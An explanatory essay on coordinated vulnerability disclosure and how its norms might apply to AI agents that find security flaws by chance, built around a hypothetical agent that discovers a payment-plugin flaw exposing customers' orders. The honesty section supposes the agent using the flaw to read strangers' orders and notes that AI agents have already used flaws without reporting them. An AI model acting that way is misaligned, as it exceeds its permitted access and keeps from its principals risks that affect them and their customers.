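# Coordinated disclosure of security flaws found by chance, and what its rules suggest for AI agents

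## What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and what changes when a flaw is found by chance?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a convention for handling newly discovered security flaws. The person who discovers a flaw privately tells the people who can repair the product and gives them time to work on it. The details become public later, on a date that both sides have agreed or that the discoverer announced at the start. Security researchers and software companies developed this convention through debate from the early 1990s onwards, mostly with deliberate searchers in mind. But many flaws are found by chance. In 2024, for example, an engineer investigating slow logins discovered the xz backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used compression library. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code or using websites, can also find flaws by chance, and it is far from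 clear how much of the convention should apply to them.

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a program or series of steps that takes advantage of it. *(Ir-)responsible disclosure of software vulnerabilities and the risk of criminal liability* (Brodowski, 2015) describes a proof of concept as a small example program that shows that a flaw can be exploited and how. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Many flaws also get a number in a shared public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. For example, the xz backdoor is CVE-2024-3094.

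The finder is the person, organisation or AI agent that discovers the flaw, and the vendor is whoever makes or maintains the affected product, including unpaid maintainers of open-source software. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, also distinguishes the reporter, who tells the vendor and may not be the finder, and the deployer, who must install the patch on a working system. A coordinator is a go-between that passes reports along and helps when the two sides cannot reach each other or agree. CERT/CC is the oldest well-known coordinator and has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, so CERT/CC treats deployment, not publication, as the end of the process.

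### What a finder can do

The simplest option is to say nothing. The flaw then stays unfixed, and the finder has to hope that nobody malicious finds it.

A finder can also sell information about a flaw. Brodowski lists the possible buyers as the software's developers, criminals, and state officials who want zero-days (flaws the vendor does not yet know about). Many organisations now run bug bounties, programmes that pay for reports of flaws in listed systems under stated rules, so payment alone no longer makes a sale disreputable; that depends on what the buyer means to do with the information.

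The finder can also report the flaw to the vendor and do nothing more, which Brodowski calls limited disclosure. The vendor alone then decides whether to repair the flaw and whether to tell users, and a vendor that fears bad publicity may do neither. Full disclosure, at the other extreme, means publishing the flaw at once without waiting for a repair. People who favour it fear that attackers may already be using the flaw. Users who know about it can switch the software off for a while or check whether someone has already broken in. But publishing also reveals the flaw to attackers who did not know about it.

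CVD combines the private report with a commitment to publish. The private stage gives the vendor a head start on attackers, and the coming publication puts pressure on the vendor to fix the flaw in that time.

Within any of these options, the finder chooses how much to reveal. A description in words, a patch and a proof of concept can each help an attacker, as Brodowski points out, though the proof of concept helps most. The finder can therefore warn users to disable a feature well before publishing code that could be used to attack it.

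### An ordinary case

Suppose a researcher testing a photo viewer on her own laptop finds that a very long file name crashes it. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) gives the fullest early description of what should happen next. The order of its steps has held up well, but current deadlines differ from those it lists.

She first checks that she can reproduce the crash and that nobody has already reported it. She does not need to build a working attack. Christey and Wysopal consider it enough evidence if a long string of As overwrites the part of the processor's memory that determines which instruction runs next.

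Next she has to find someone to tell. Some vendors publish a security address on their website, and since 2022 there has been a standard way to do this. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) describes the standard, a small text file called security.txt that sits at a fixed place on the website and gives a contact address, an expiry date and often a link to the vendor's rules for reporters. If she finds no address, or nobody answers, she turns to a coordinator and passes on a list of the contacts she tried. Her report contains everything she knows, including any code that would let the vendor reproduce the crash, and she records the date she sent it.

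Under Christey and Wysopal's timetable, the vendor confirms receipt within 7 days and gives a clear response within 10. Its engineers reproduce the crash and then look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the product, because other people will look for them as soon as the first flaw is public. If other companies have built the same code into their own products, the vendor warns them or asks a coordinator to do it. The vendor updates her every week and aims to resolve the flaw within 30 days of her report. If it cannot, it must give her specific reasons, and she allows more time if it is evidently trying. She tests the patch when there is one.

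Then the two sides settle on a release date. The vendor publishes the patch with an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and the remedy, and credits her for the discovery. It may also ask for a grace period of up to 30 days, in which customers install the patch while she holds back details that would help someone write an exploit. Holding them back gives little protection, because anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one and work out what changed. Christey and Wysopal told vendors and customers not to assume that missing details would prevent an attack. If the vendor never resolves the flaw, she works with a coordinator to announce it without a patch.

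### The quarrels behind the convention

In the early 1990s, a system administrator could learn about a new flaw by waiting for an advisory from CERT, as the centre was then known. Goerzen and Coleman describe these advisories as vague in *From subversives to CEOs*, because an intermediary processed each report first and might remove information. On 5 November 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post a flaw in full. The first message in its archive discussed a recent CERT advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the sender for giving him exactly what he wanted without "a bunch of legal noise".

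The dispute that followed was about who benefits from publication. Supporters of full disclosure argued that the underground already knew the attack methods, so publication mainly helped defenders catch up. Opponents replied that it helped attackers, and that using it to push vendors into repairs was close to extortion. An underlying factual question was whether vendors repair flaws faster when they expect publication. Spafford, in *Re: FIRST and CERT*, a 1994 message, thought that few would respond faster, or at all. Miller (1994), in *Re: Security through obscurity, etc.*, took the opposite view. He preferred 8lgm, a group that published flaws on Bugtraq, to CERT because 8lgm's threat to publish soon was credible enough to make vendors react.

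Microsoft's history gives Miller some support. In 1997 a free-software developer, Jeremy Allison, released a tool that let anyone with administrator access to a Windows NT machine extract its users' passwords in scrambled form. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw. Hackers kept up the campaign for years with conference talks and attack tools, and by 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority and Microsoft was hiring some of its former critics. But the change took five years, other things were going on at the time, and Goerzen and Coleman rely partly on interviews with hackers of that period. I think this is decent evidence that sustained public embarrassment can change how a large company behaves. It is much weaker evidence on whether publishing a particular flaw early gets that flaw repaired sooner.

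People were already looking for a middle way. In 1994, one Bugtraq contributor proposed waiting until a patch existed and then announcing it together with the flaw. Myrto (1994), in *Re: In reply to comments about new policy*, agreed warmly but described a slightly different scheme. The finder would tell the vendor first, then publish a partial warning with notice that the rest would follow in about a week, and then publish everything, with a fix if at all possible. The difference matters more than Myrto suggested because it lets the finder control the date. Under the first proposal the vendor controls it, since nothing is announced until the vendor produces a patch.

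By 2000 vendors were complaining that researchers never gave them a chance, and some appealed to an "unwritten" standard of advance notice. A researcher who went by the name rain forest puppy wrote one down in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000), presented that June as a personal policy that others were free to copy. The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), took in some 400 suggestions. It gave vendors five working days to reply and required them to send word at least every five working days after that. Vendors that kept in touch could expect as much time as the repair reasonably needed, but if they went silent they could expect the flaw to be made public. In rain forest puppy's view, vendors were not strictly owed any notice. In return for giving it, the researcher could hope for credit and a joint announcement,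 though not for money, which might look like extortion.

RFPolicy bound only the researchers who adopted it. Steve Christey, of the research organisation MITRE, and Chris Wysopal, of the security company @stake, wanted vendors to have written duties as well. According to eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, their draft of February 2002 grew out of discussions at a Microsoft conference the previous November. Christey (2002), in *it's all about timing*, acknowledged that much of the draft came from RFPolicy. It added a matching duty for vendors, who should respond within the number of days that researchers should give them.

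The pair submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets the internet's technical standards, and soon withdrew it. Many people in its security group doubted that the task force should set rules for human conduct. There was little agreement on the draft's content either. Christey (2002), in *Re: Status of draft-christey-wysopal-vuln-disclosure-00.txt*, recalled that even the most basic point, 30 days' notice before publication, was criticized by researchers who wanted less and vendors who wanted more. Much of the criticism that eWeek reported was about the word "responsible" and what the draft meant by it. Calling one procedure responsible implies that everyone who publishes sooner is irresponsible. "Coordinated" has since largely replaced the word. The same summer, some Bugtraq readers who thought the list had strayed from its purpose set up a new one called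 Full-Disclosure.

ISO and IEC eventually set standards for the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), usually known by its number, 29147, covers how a vendor should receive reports from outside and publish remedies. It replaced a first edition from February 2014. ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2024 and now lists it as due for revision. A companion standard, 30111, covers how the vendor investigates a report, sets priorities and develops a repair. Its current edition is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019). Together the two standards largely settle what a competent vendor does with a report, but both address vendors, and 29147 is for vendors who choose to practise disclosure.

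Custom, and policies that individual finders announce for themselves, still govern the finder's side of disclosure. Many security researchers like it that way. Bugtraq came back under new management in August 2026, after more than five years without a post. Bugtraq (2026) quoted a welcome from Jeff Moss, the founder of the hacker conference DEF CON: "I believe the bug belongs to the finder".

### The finder who was not looking

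Moss's principle suits the researcher with the photo viewer, who used her own laptop in her own time. But it is a rather poor fit for an incidental finder, someone who discovers a flaw while doing work for another purpose.

Coordinated disclosure has always covered chance discoveries. Christey and Wysopal listed flaws found by accident alongside those found by deliberate testing. A chance find is not necessarily hard to handle. Brodowski gives the example of a "random find" by a freelance security researcher who notices a vulnerability while looking through open-source code. This researcher has no client or deadline, and the licence lets anyone read the code, whereas most people who stumble on a flaw at work are less free.

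First, people who find a flaw by chance usually have no permission to test for it. A researcher can work on her own copy of a program, or under a bug bounty whose rules list what she may test. The incidental finder is typically inside somebody else's running system, with permission to do something else there. Christey and Wysopal wanted finders to confirm that a flaw is real and repeatable before reporting it, but on a live system every further attempt is an unauthorised test and may expose a stranger's data. They accepted that some finders may be unable to check properly, such as a consultant who notices a problem in a product that a customer uses and has only temporary access to it. A less detailed report is therefore acceptable, but it leaves more work for the vendor, and Neef and colleagues' survey of large German firms found that companies already complain about the uneven quality of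 the reports they receive.

Incidental finders also have no plan for reporting. Unlike a professional, someone who has never reported a flaw may not know where to write, what to attach or that coordinators exist. Neef and colleagues cite earlier research in which finders did not know whom to contact, spent a lot of time trying and sometimes met with hostility. The situation is improving at some of Europe's largest firms. Among the 40 companies in Germany's main share index, adoption of CVD programmes rose from 50% in 2023 to over 90% in 2025. I would not expect adoption to be as high among small software makers.

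Someone who finds a flaw by chance also has other work to do. Coordinated disclosure ordinarily relies on the finder being available for weeks to answer the vendor's questions, test the patch and negotiate dates. A contractor whose engagement ends on Friday cannot promise that. Christey and Wysopal advised finders who are short of time to tell the vendor and suggest someone else who could help, such as a coordinator. They specifically warned against skipping ahead to publication.

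I think the difference that causes the most trouble is that somebody else often has a claim to the information. The incidental finder learned of the flaw inside a client's system, on the client's time, and perhaps under a contract that makes everything seen there confidential. Christey and Wysopal knew of finders whose own organisations forbade them to contact the vendor. They suggested that a coordinator might do it instead. That would get the report to the vendor, but the finder might not be free to tell the coordinator either. The vendor may also have a claim. Brodowski argued that under German law as it stood in 2015, the mere existence of a flaw in a closed-source program could count as its maker's trade secret.

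A client that runs the faulty product is a deployer, and its interests may be mixed. It may badly want to know about the flaw today but also want nobody else to hear that its systems are vulnerable.

### A flaw in a payment plugin

One example combines these difficulties. The owner of a web shop asks an AI agent to make the checkout faster. The shop takes payments through a plugin, an add-on that another company wrote and maintains. While working on the checkout, the agent notices an unrelated security flaw. The web address of each order page contains a number, and anyone who changes that number sees another customer's order, because the plugin never checks whether the person asking for an order is the one who placed it. Exploiting the flaw takes only a browser and no particular skill.

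The shop's customers are exposed as long as the plugin runs in its present form, and so are the customers of the thousands of other shops that use it. Only the company behind the plugin can repair the code. In CVD terms, the agent is the finder, that company is the vendor, and the shops are deployers, including the agent's client. Nobody asked the agent for a security review, and the slow checkout it was working on still isn't fixed.

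## Must someone who comes across a flaw report it?

Someone who comes across a flaw usually doesn't have to report it. Most disclosure norms describe how to report well once a finder has decided to report. Even rain forest puppy's policy treated advance notice to vendors as a courtesy. Bug bounties pay for reports but don't penalise anyone for keeping quiet. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of the teams that deal with break-ins and flaws, publishes guidelines for flaws that affect many vendors at once, but only as a collection of best practices.

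The law is similar, at least in Germany. Brodowski explains that German law generally holds people responsible for what they do, but for what they fail to do only on some special ground, such as a statute, a contract or having created the danger. His freelance researcher with the "random find" therefore does not have to tell anyone. Suppose instead that a developer sells a program for €100 a copy, later discovers a flaw in it, foresees that criminals will use it and says nothing. Brodowski concluded in 2015 that even this developer generally had no duty to act, because the break-ins would be somebody else's intentional crime and ordinary licence contracts did not oblige sellers to repair flaws.

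### Professional codes and contracts

Professional ethics is stricter. Under principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", of the Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, computing professionals must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If their leaders do nothing, they may have to blow the whistle. This duty applies however a professional came to see the signs, so an engineer who ran into the payment plugin's flaw while speeding up a checkout would have to tell someone.

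The same principle includes a warning that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", and professionals should assess the situation carefully before they report. This applies especially to people who find flaws by chance. Someone who changes a number in a web address and sees a stranger's order may have found a serious flaw, or may simply be using an administrator's account that can open every order. If it is only the account, a shop that closes its checkout in response loses a day's sales needlessly. Since the finder is often not allowed to test further, it is usually sensible to report the suspicion and say how uncertain it is.

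FIRST's ethics code for members of response teams (FIRST, 2019) treats how to disclose a vulnerability separately from whether to tell anyone. Members who learn of a vulnerability should follow coordinated disclosure. Under the duty to inform, members whose information could affect safety or security should tell the relevant parties, or others who can help. FIRST uses "should" as internet standards do, so a member may depart from either duty for good reasons after weighing the consequences.

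FIRST also addresses finders who have promised confidentiality. If a duty to inform prevents a member from keeping something confidential, the member should immediately tell the information's owner about the conflict. A contractor who finds a flaw while working in a client's system would therefore tell the client that the vendor needs to know. When no option satisfies every duty, FIRST recommends talking to a colleague and choosing the option that breaches the code least, under protest if necessary.

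CERT/CC's *Ethical Considerations* quotes a code in which system administrators promise to "disclose promptly factors that might pose unexamined risks or dangers".

A contract can turn such expectations into an enforceable duty. Brodowski gives the example of a researcher whom a client has hired specifically to look for vulnerabilities. An employment contract can have the same effect. An administrator hired to keep a network secure can hardly withhold a known flaw from the employer, although a web designer's contract may include no such duty. Any contractual duty to report is normally owed to the employer or client, not to the vendor or the public.

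### Laws that bind vendors

Until recently, vendors were almost as free as finders to decide whether to report a flaw. According to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), companies' past disclosure was mainly voluntary rather than legally required. That changed in the European Union on 11 September 2026, when the reporting duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on the security of connected hardware and software, took effect. Most of the Act's other duties do not apply until 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties already cover products that were on the market before that date, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

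Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must report active exploitation of a flaw in their product and any severe incident that affects the product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a remedy becomes available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

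The manufacturer files its reports through a single EU platform. They go to the national incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, except in unusual cases, to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, at the same time. The national team then informs its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available, though in exceptional circumstances it may delay this on security grounds.

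The duty does not cover routine bugs or flaws that the vendor patches before anyone exploits them, as TechTarget points out. Manufacturers also do not have to search their old products for flaws. The duty depends on what they know, and Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, warns that a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting deadline.

None of this obliges an outside finder to do anything. *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes the reporting duty as the manufacturer's, for its own product. But a finder's report can trigger that duty. Assuming the Act covers the payment plugin, its makers would have nothing to notify if the web shop's agent told them only that anyone could change the order number, because there would be no sign of exploitation. If the agent also sent logs showing a stranger paging through thousands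 of orders, the makers would have a day to warn the authorities. The same deadline would apply to Brodowski's silent seller if he traded in the EU today and learned of a break-in.

China went further with its Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect on 1 September 2021. They require vendors to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. For outside finders, the provisions mostly regulate how they disclose. They encourage finders to tell the vendor. Those who publish must normally wait until the vendor has a remedy, and may not pass unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor. An outside researcher who tells nobody does not appear to break the provisions.

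### The case for silence

The lack of a duty to report may do little harm. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that if a well-meaning finder keeps a flaw secret, there is no reason to expect break-ins unless attackers learn of it some other way. But reporting the flaw leads to a patch, which attackers can study to learn about the flaw and break into machines that haven't been patched.

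Rescorla made this into a calculation. Let Cpub be the cost of the attacks that follow publication. If the finder reports the flaw, society pays Cpub. If she stays silent and nobody else ever finds it, society pays nothing. If an attacker does find it, there is first a period of secret attacks, which costs Cpriv, and then the flaw comes out anyway and Cpub follows. Where p is the probability of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected damage only if

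p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

For example, if secret attacks would do half as much damage as public ones, rediscovery must be more than two-thirds likely before reporting pays.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked at how quickly people found flaws in programs as the programs aged. Finds should become rarer if searching uses up a limited supply of flaws, but he saw little sign of this. At best, the data suggested that half the flaws would remain after about two and a half years, and he could not rule out that the supply was not shrinking at all. If the supply were practically endless, two people would seldom find the same flaw.

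Rescorla then supposed that attackers would eventually find every flaw. Even then, delay has some value, because people would rather suffer harm later than now. If future harm is discounted at 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to cause about 12% more harm than discovery by a friendly researcher to justify reporting at once. He doubted that the difference was that large, partly because secret attacks tend to come to light. He deliberately chose several assumptions that favoured disclosure, such as treating every later finder as an attacker. But he admitted that his data were poor, and that the calculation changes if attackers are already using the flaw.

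Critics first disputed the low value of p. Thor Lancelot Simon, a reader of the mailing list where Rescorla announced the paper, wrote that in his experience other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study, but answered that fairly obvious and serious bugs could survive for years before anyone reported them publicly. A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* used cleaner data from the operating system OpenBSD and found signs that OpenBSD's supply of flaws was running down. It also found that people often rediscovered flaws in Microsoft products within a fairly short time. Ozment called neither result conclusive. CyberScoop later compared estimates of the rediscovery rate that ranged from under 6% to about 20%.

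Those figures are too high to ignore, but they do not by themselves justify disclosure. If p is 20%, Rescorla's inequality holds only when secret attacks cost more than four times as much as public ones. Tödtmann (2004) objected on the same mailing list that Rescorla pictured secret attackers as a small group working by hand. They might instead release a self-spreading program (a worm) before any patch existed, which could make Cpriv enormous.

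Cpub can also be much smaller than Rescorla's main case assumes. He acknowledged that automatic patching would reduce it, and that the calculation would change if a vendor could repair a flaw without revealing it. A company that runs a faulty website on its own servers can often do this, fixing the code in an afternoon without attackers hearing about it. Almost any chance of rediscovery then justifies a private report. The payment plugin is a harder case, because its makers must send an update to thousands of shops, and anyone can study the update. Even so, the agent has no reason under this argument to keep the flaw from the shop's owner, who can switch the plugin off without making the flaw public.

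AI agents probably weaken the case for silence further. Rescorla assumed that researchers look at different parts of a program and so find mostly different flaws. If thousands of copies of one AI model work on shops that use the same plugin and one copy comes across a flaw, others are likely to find it too.

Governments may also keep quiet so that they can use the flaw themselves. The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying and other offensive operations. "Equities" means the competing interests at stake. The process dates from the Obama administration, and the White House first published its unclassified charter in November 2017, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

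The U.S. government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Ten of them were reconsidered from earlier years, so a decision to withhold a flaw need not be permanent. Outsiders cannot tell what share of all known flaws this was, because the number submitted for review goes to Congress in a classified report and agencies can exclude some flaws from review, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

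The best argument for withholding a flaw is that the intelligence it provides may protect more people than a patch would. The reply is that a government cannot reserve a flaw for its own use. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* cites WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive attacks of 2017, as reminders that criminals can exploit the same flaws as spies. Attackers do not always need to rediscover these flaws, either. The US government lost control of some of its hacking tools, and others then used them in large attacks. Rescorla's inequality does not include this risk of theft. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) now argue that the process must change because of the coming flood of flaws found with AI.

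Even if the process makes sense for a government, it does little to justify an ordinary finder's silence. Officials weigh a definite use for the flaw against the danger to the public. A contractor or an AI agent that stays silent normally has no legitimate use for the flaw, and nobody reviews the decision.

### Honesty and forthrightness

Suppose the web shop's agent finishes its job and correctly reports that the checkout now loads in half the time. The agent has not lied, even though it does not mention that any customer can read any other customer's order.

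Honesty, in the narrow sense, governs what someone asserts and the beliefs they try to create. Forthrightness means volunteering information others would want. If the shop's owner asks whether the agent noticed anything else wrong, an honest agent has to answer truthfully or openly decline, but she has no particular reason to ask.

A rule against deception does not stop a finder from using the flaw, either. The agent could open strangers' orders to get realistic test data and still describe its test results accurately. A rule about permission, such as FIRST's duty to act only on systems one is authorised to access, forbids this. AI agents have already used flaws without reporting them.

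Silence can sometimes deceive. If the owner had ordered a security review, she would reasonably take a report that left out the flaw to mean that the agent had found nothing of the kind. Still, it seems clearer to treat volunteering information as a separate duty than to argue that honesty alone requires a report because people always expect to hear about dangers. Every report leaves things out, and a ban on deception gives little help in deciding which omissions matter. The ACM largely separates the two duties, placing the duty to report risks under avoiding harm. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) describes the ACM's honesty principle in terms of false claims and fabricated data, although that principle also calls for openness about a system's problems.

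A duty to report a flaw unprompted has to specify what triggers it, who receives the report and when it is due. Existing rules differ widely on all three.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, principle 1.2 | Computing professionals | Any sign of a system risk that might cause harm | Not named; whistleblowing if leaders fail to act | None |
| FIRST, duty to inform | Members of response teams | Information that could affect safety or security | Relevant parties, or others who can help | None |
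| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Active exploitation of a flaw, or a severe incident | National CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
| China's 2021 provisions | Vendors | Learning of a flaw in their own product | The ministry | Two days |

The ethics codes have broad triggers for reporting and leave the rest to the individual's judgement, which suits an experienced professional who can ask a colleague. The laws are exact because regulators can hardly punish a late report without knowing when it was due. Neither approach fits the agent in the web shop very well. It might report every oddity it saw if it followed the ACM's trigger, but under the EU's it could wait until somebody had used the flaw to steal the orders.

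A workable duty to report would have to specify how serious a flaw must be and how sure the finder must be of it. It should probably also cover only flaws the finder happens to notice, much as the EU does not make manufacturers search their old products for flaws. Otherwise it could become a duty to inspect everything, which would keep an AI agent from finishing its assigned task, such as speeding up a checkout.

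The recipient needs to be someone who can act on the report and whom the finder is allowed to tell. The phrase "relevant parties" includes both the shop's owner and the plugin's makers, so the agent can't use it to choose between them.

The time limit needs a starting point. Addleshaw Goddard advise manufacturers to define what counts as becoming aware, and who decides. An agent might become aware when a stranger's order first appears on the page, or only when it works out why it appeared. A 24-hour limit is also too long for an agent that finishes its task in twenty minutes and then stops running.

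## Who is told first, and who after that?

A finder who decides to report a flaw normally tells the vendor first, and tells nobody else until the vendor has had a chance to fix it. CERT/CC usually recommends this order to people who ask for its help.

One reason for the rule is that everyone else depends on the vendor for a repair. The other reason is secrecy, since any recipient may leak. If each of n recipients leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

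1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 1% with 10 recipients, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000, according to CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*. When researchers found severe flaws in Log4j, a logging library that many other products contain, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors and was fairly sure it had missed a few. At the same odds, a leak would be about 81% likely. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and some recipients are more discreet than others. But several people at each vendor usually work on a case, so a count of vendors probably understates the risk.

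Telling an extra person can be worth the risk if that person can do something useful with the news right away. The vendor can start on a patch, while most users can only wait for it. CERT/CC also considers a short embargo more reliable protection against leaks than a short list of recipients, because a flaw in a shared component may affect hundreds of vendors who all need to know.

### From the security contact to the public

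The finder first needs a contact address, and these have become much easier to find at large German firms. In spring 2023 and again in January 2025, Neef and colleagues searched the websites of the 40 companies in Germany's main share index, and the web generally, for a security.txt file or a public disclosure programme. By the second search, only three companies had neither. This was mainly because more companies had added security.txt files, with the number rising from 10 in 2023 to 35 in 2025.

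The study also found that messages to guessed addresses often bounce. In 2023, the researchers emailed a questionnaire to 36 of the companies' security teams. They had found a specific address for ten of these. For the other 26 they tried the generic "security@" address that an internet standard recommends, and 12 of those messages bounced. All four completed questionnaires from that round came from the specific addresses. This is good evidence against guessing, but weaker evidence that the published channels work, because the researchers sent questionnaires rather than reports of real flaws. Only eight companies answered the questions in either year.

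The report should go through a private channel. Someone who finds a flaw by chance can easily get this wrong, because programmers usually report bugs in open-source projects on a public issue tracker. Posting a security flaw there amounts to full disclosure. Many projects accept private reports by email or through a separate form on GitHub, where they keep their code.

If the vendor doesn't reply, the finder can turn to a coordinator. CERT/CC's *What is Coordination?* suggests doing so after about two weeks of silence. Some finders wait longer, such as Mindgard, whose *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows for a coordinator after at least three attempts to reach the vendor over 30 days or more. A finder may also go to CERT/CC at once if the flaw affects several vendors or could cause damage on a national scale, or if the finder wants to stay anonymous.

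Coordinators don't take every case. CERT/CC usually answers a request within a day or two, but it often declines reports about software with few users, and reports with neither a proof of concept nor a proposed patch. A contractor who happens to notice something odd in a niche product, and has no permission to test it, may need a coordinator's help more than a professional researcher does but be less likely to get it.

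If CERT/CC turns a finder down, the finder can try the vendor again and, if that fails, publish. CERT/CC advises giving users enough information to protect themselves but leaving out a complete proof of concept. It also recommends sending the vendor a draft before publishing, which sometimes gets a reply when earlier messages did not. In CERT/CC's view, the finder owns the information and may publish it at any time, even while CERT/CC is handling the case. But it warns that a non-disclosure agreement may bind the finder or the finder's company, and tells finders to check before sending CERT/CC anything.

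Other vendors come next if the flaw affects their products too. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two such situations, one of which is a vertical supply chain, where many products contain the same faulty library. The finder typically reports to the maker of the product where the flaw appeared, who traces it to the library and tells the library's developers. They write one fix, and every company that uses the library then has to build it into its own product. A fix for a library in Android phones might have to pass from the library's developers to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer and then to the mobile network before it reached users.

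In a horizontal supply chain, different companies have made the same mistake in their own code, perhaps because they copied it from the same tutorial, so there is no single fix to pass along. CERT/CC once found more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to check properly whether an encrypted connection led to the right server. It coordinated with thousands of vendors, which an individual finder could hardly do.

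Vendors who hear late have no patch ready when the others publish, which exposes their customers, but telling every vendor early increases the risk of a leak. CERT/CC admits that a coordinator is almost certain either to miss somebody or to keep vendors with finished patches waiting for slower ones.

Users and the public usually learn of a flaw at the same time, through the advisory. Large service providers are sometimes told earlier, particularly when they can block an attack before a patch exists or when the flaw threatens the systems that would distribute the patch. A provider that isn't told early may reasonably ask whether it is fair that a competitor was. CERT/CC thinks that once the disclosure arrangements become complicated enough, a leak is practically certain and the parties might as well publish.

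### When the operator did not write the software

Deployers normally come late in this order, but the owner of the web shop with the faulty payment plugin is also the finder's client. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* allows for reporters who inform a deployer directly, and there are good reasons to do so here. The finder was in her system with her permission, and she may have a contractual right to hear what the finder saw. She can also switch off the plugin today. Telling her adds one possible leak, but her shop is open to attack, so she has an interest in keeping quiet.

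An employee who finds a flaw in software the company uses would ordinarily tell the company's security team, which can protect its own systems and probably knows better how to reach the vendor.

The vendor still needs to be told even after the client knows, because the other shops would otherwise stay exposed. The client can let the finder report the flaw or report it herself, and the vendor is likely to read a message from a paying customer. If she does neither and a contract binds the finder to silence, the finder can't tell the vendor without breaking that contract.

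Who should be told first also depends on whose mistake it is. Suppose the plugin properly checks who placed each order, but a previous contractor disabled the check on this site. Then the shop is effectively the vendor, and the plugin's makers have nothing to fix. Finders often can't tell whose mistake it is, but the client may be able to find out.

An outsider faces the same division of responsibility with less help. Someone who notices a flaw on a company's website will naturally write to that company, but the faulty part may belong to a service provider. One company in Neef and colleagues' survey said that some of its providers ask it to exclude their systems from its bug bounty. A finder could therefore follow the website's rules and still have nowhere to send the report.

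Writing to every operator seldom solves this. In 2016 Stock, Pellegrino and Rossow studied large-scale attempts to warn the operators of vulnerable websites and concluded that finding a working contact was the main obstacle. A finder who emailed thousands of shops about the plugin would probably miss many of them, and anyone who received the email could leak the flaw. The plugin's makers can usually send every shop an update.

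### Two AI developers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for reporting flaws they find in other people's software. Both sets of rules start with a private report to the vendor, but they differ on which flaws they cover and what happens next.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws found in deliberate searches, by people or by AI tools, and flaws found incidentally through OpenAI's own use of third-party software. When an automated system finds a flaw, a security engineer reviews the report before OpenAI sends it. Meanwhile, a member of the disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product and, if so, brings in the relevant internal teams. In that case OpenAI is both finder and deployer, and it gets the early warning that a client would get from a contractor.

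OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent, but it leaves itself several ways around a vendor. It may share the details with national response teams, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or with similar bodies elsewhere, either as well as the vendor or instead. It may publish when:

- there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw;
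- contacting the vendor may be futile, for example because nobody answers;
- the vendor is unlikely to act, or has not acted with enough diligence;
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest;
- the law requires it.

The ground of public interest could cover almost any serious flaw, so in practice OpenAI decides when it applies. OpenAI also commits to no dates because, as *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains, its models will probably find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. This is generous to vendors, but they cannot tell from the policy how many days they can go without replying before OpenAI contacts a coordinator.

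Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* governs flaws found with its Claude models. Under this policy, the company aims to take a case to an outside coordinator if the maintainer hasn't responded within 15 days, which is close to CERT/CC's two weeks. This applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports stay under the previous policy.

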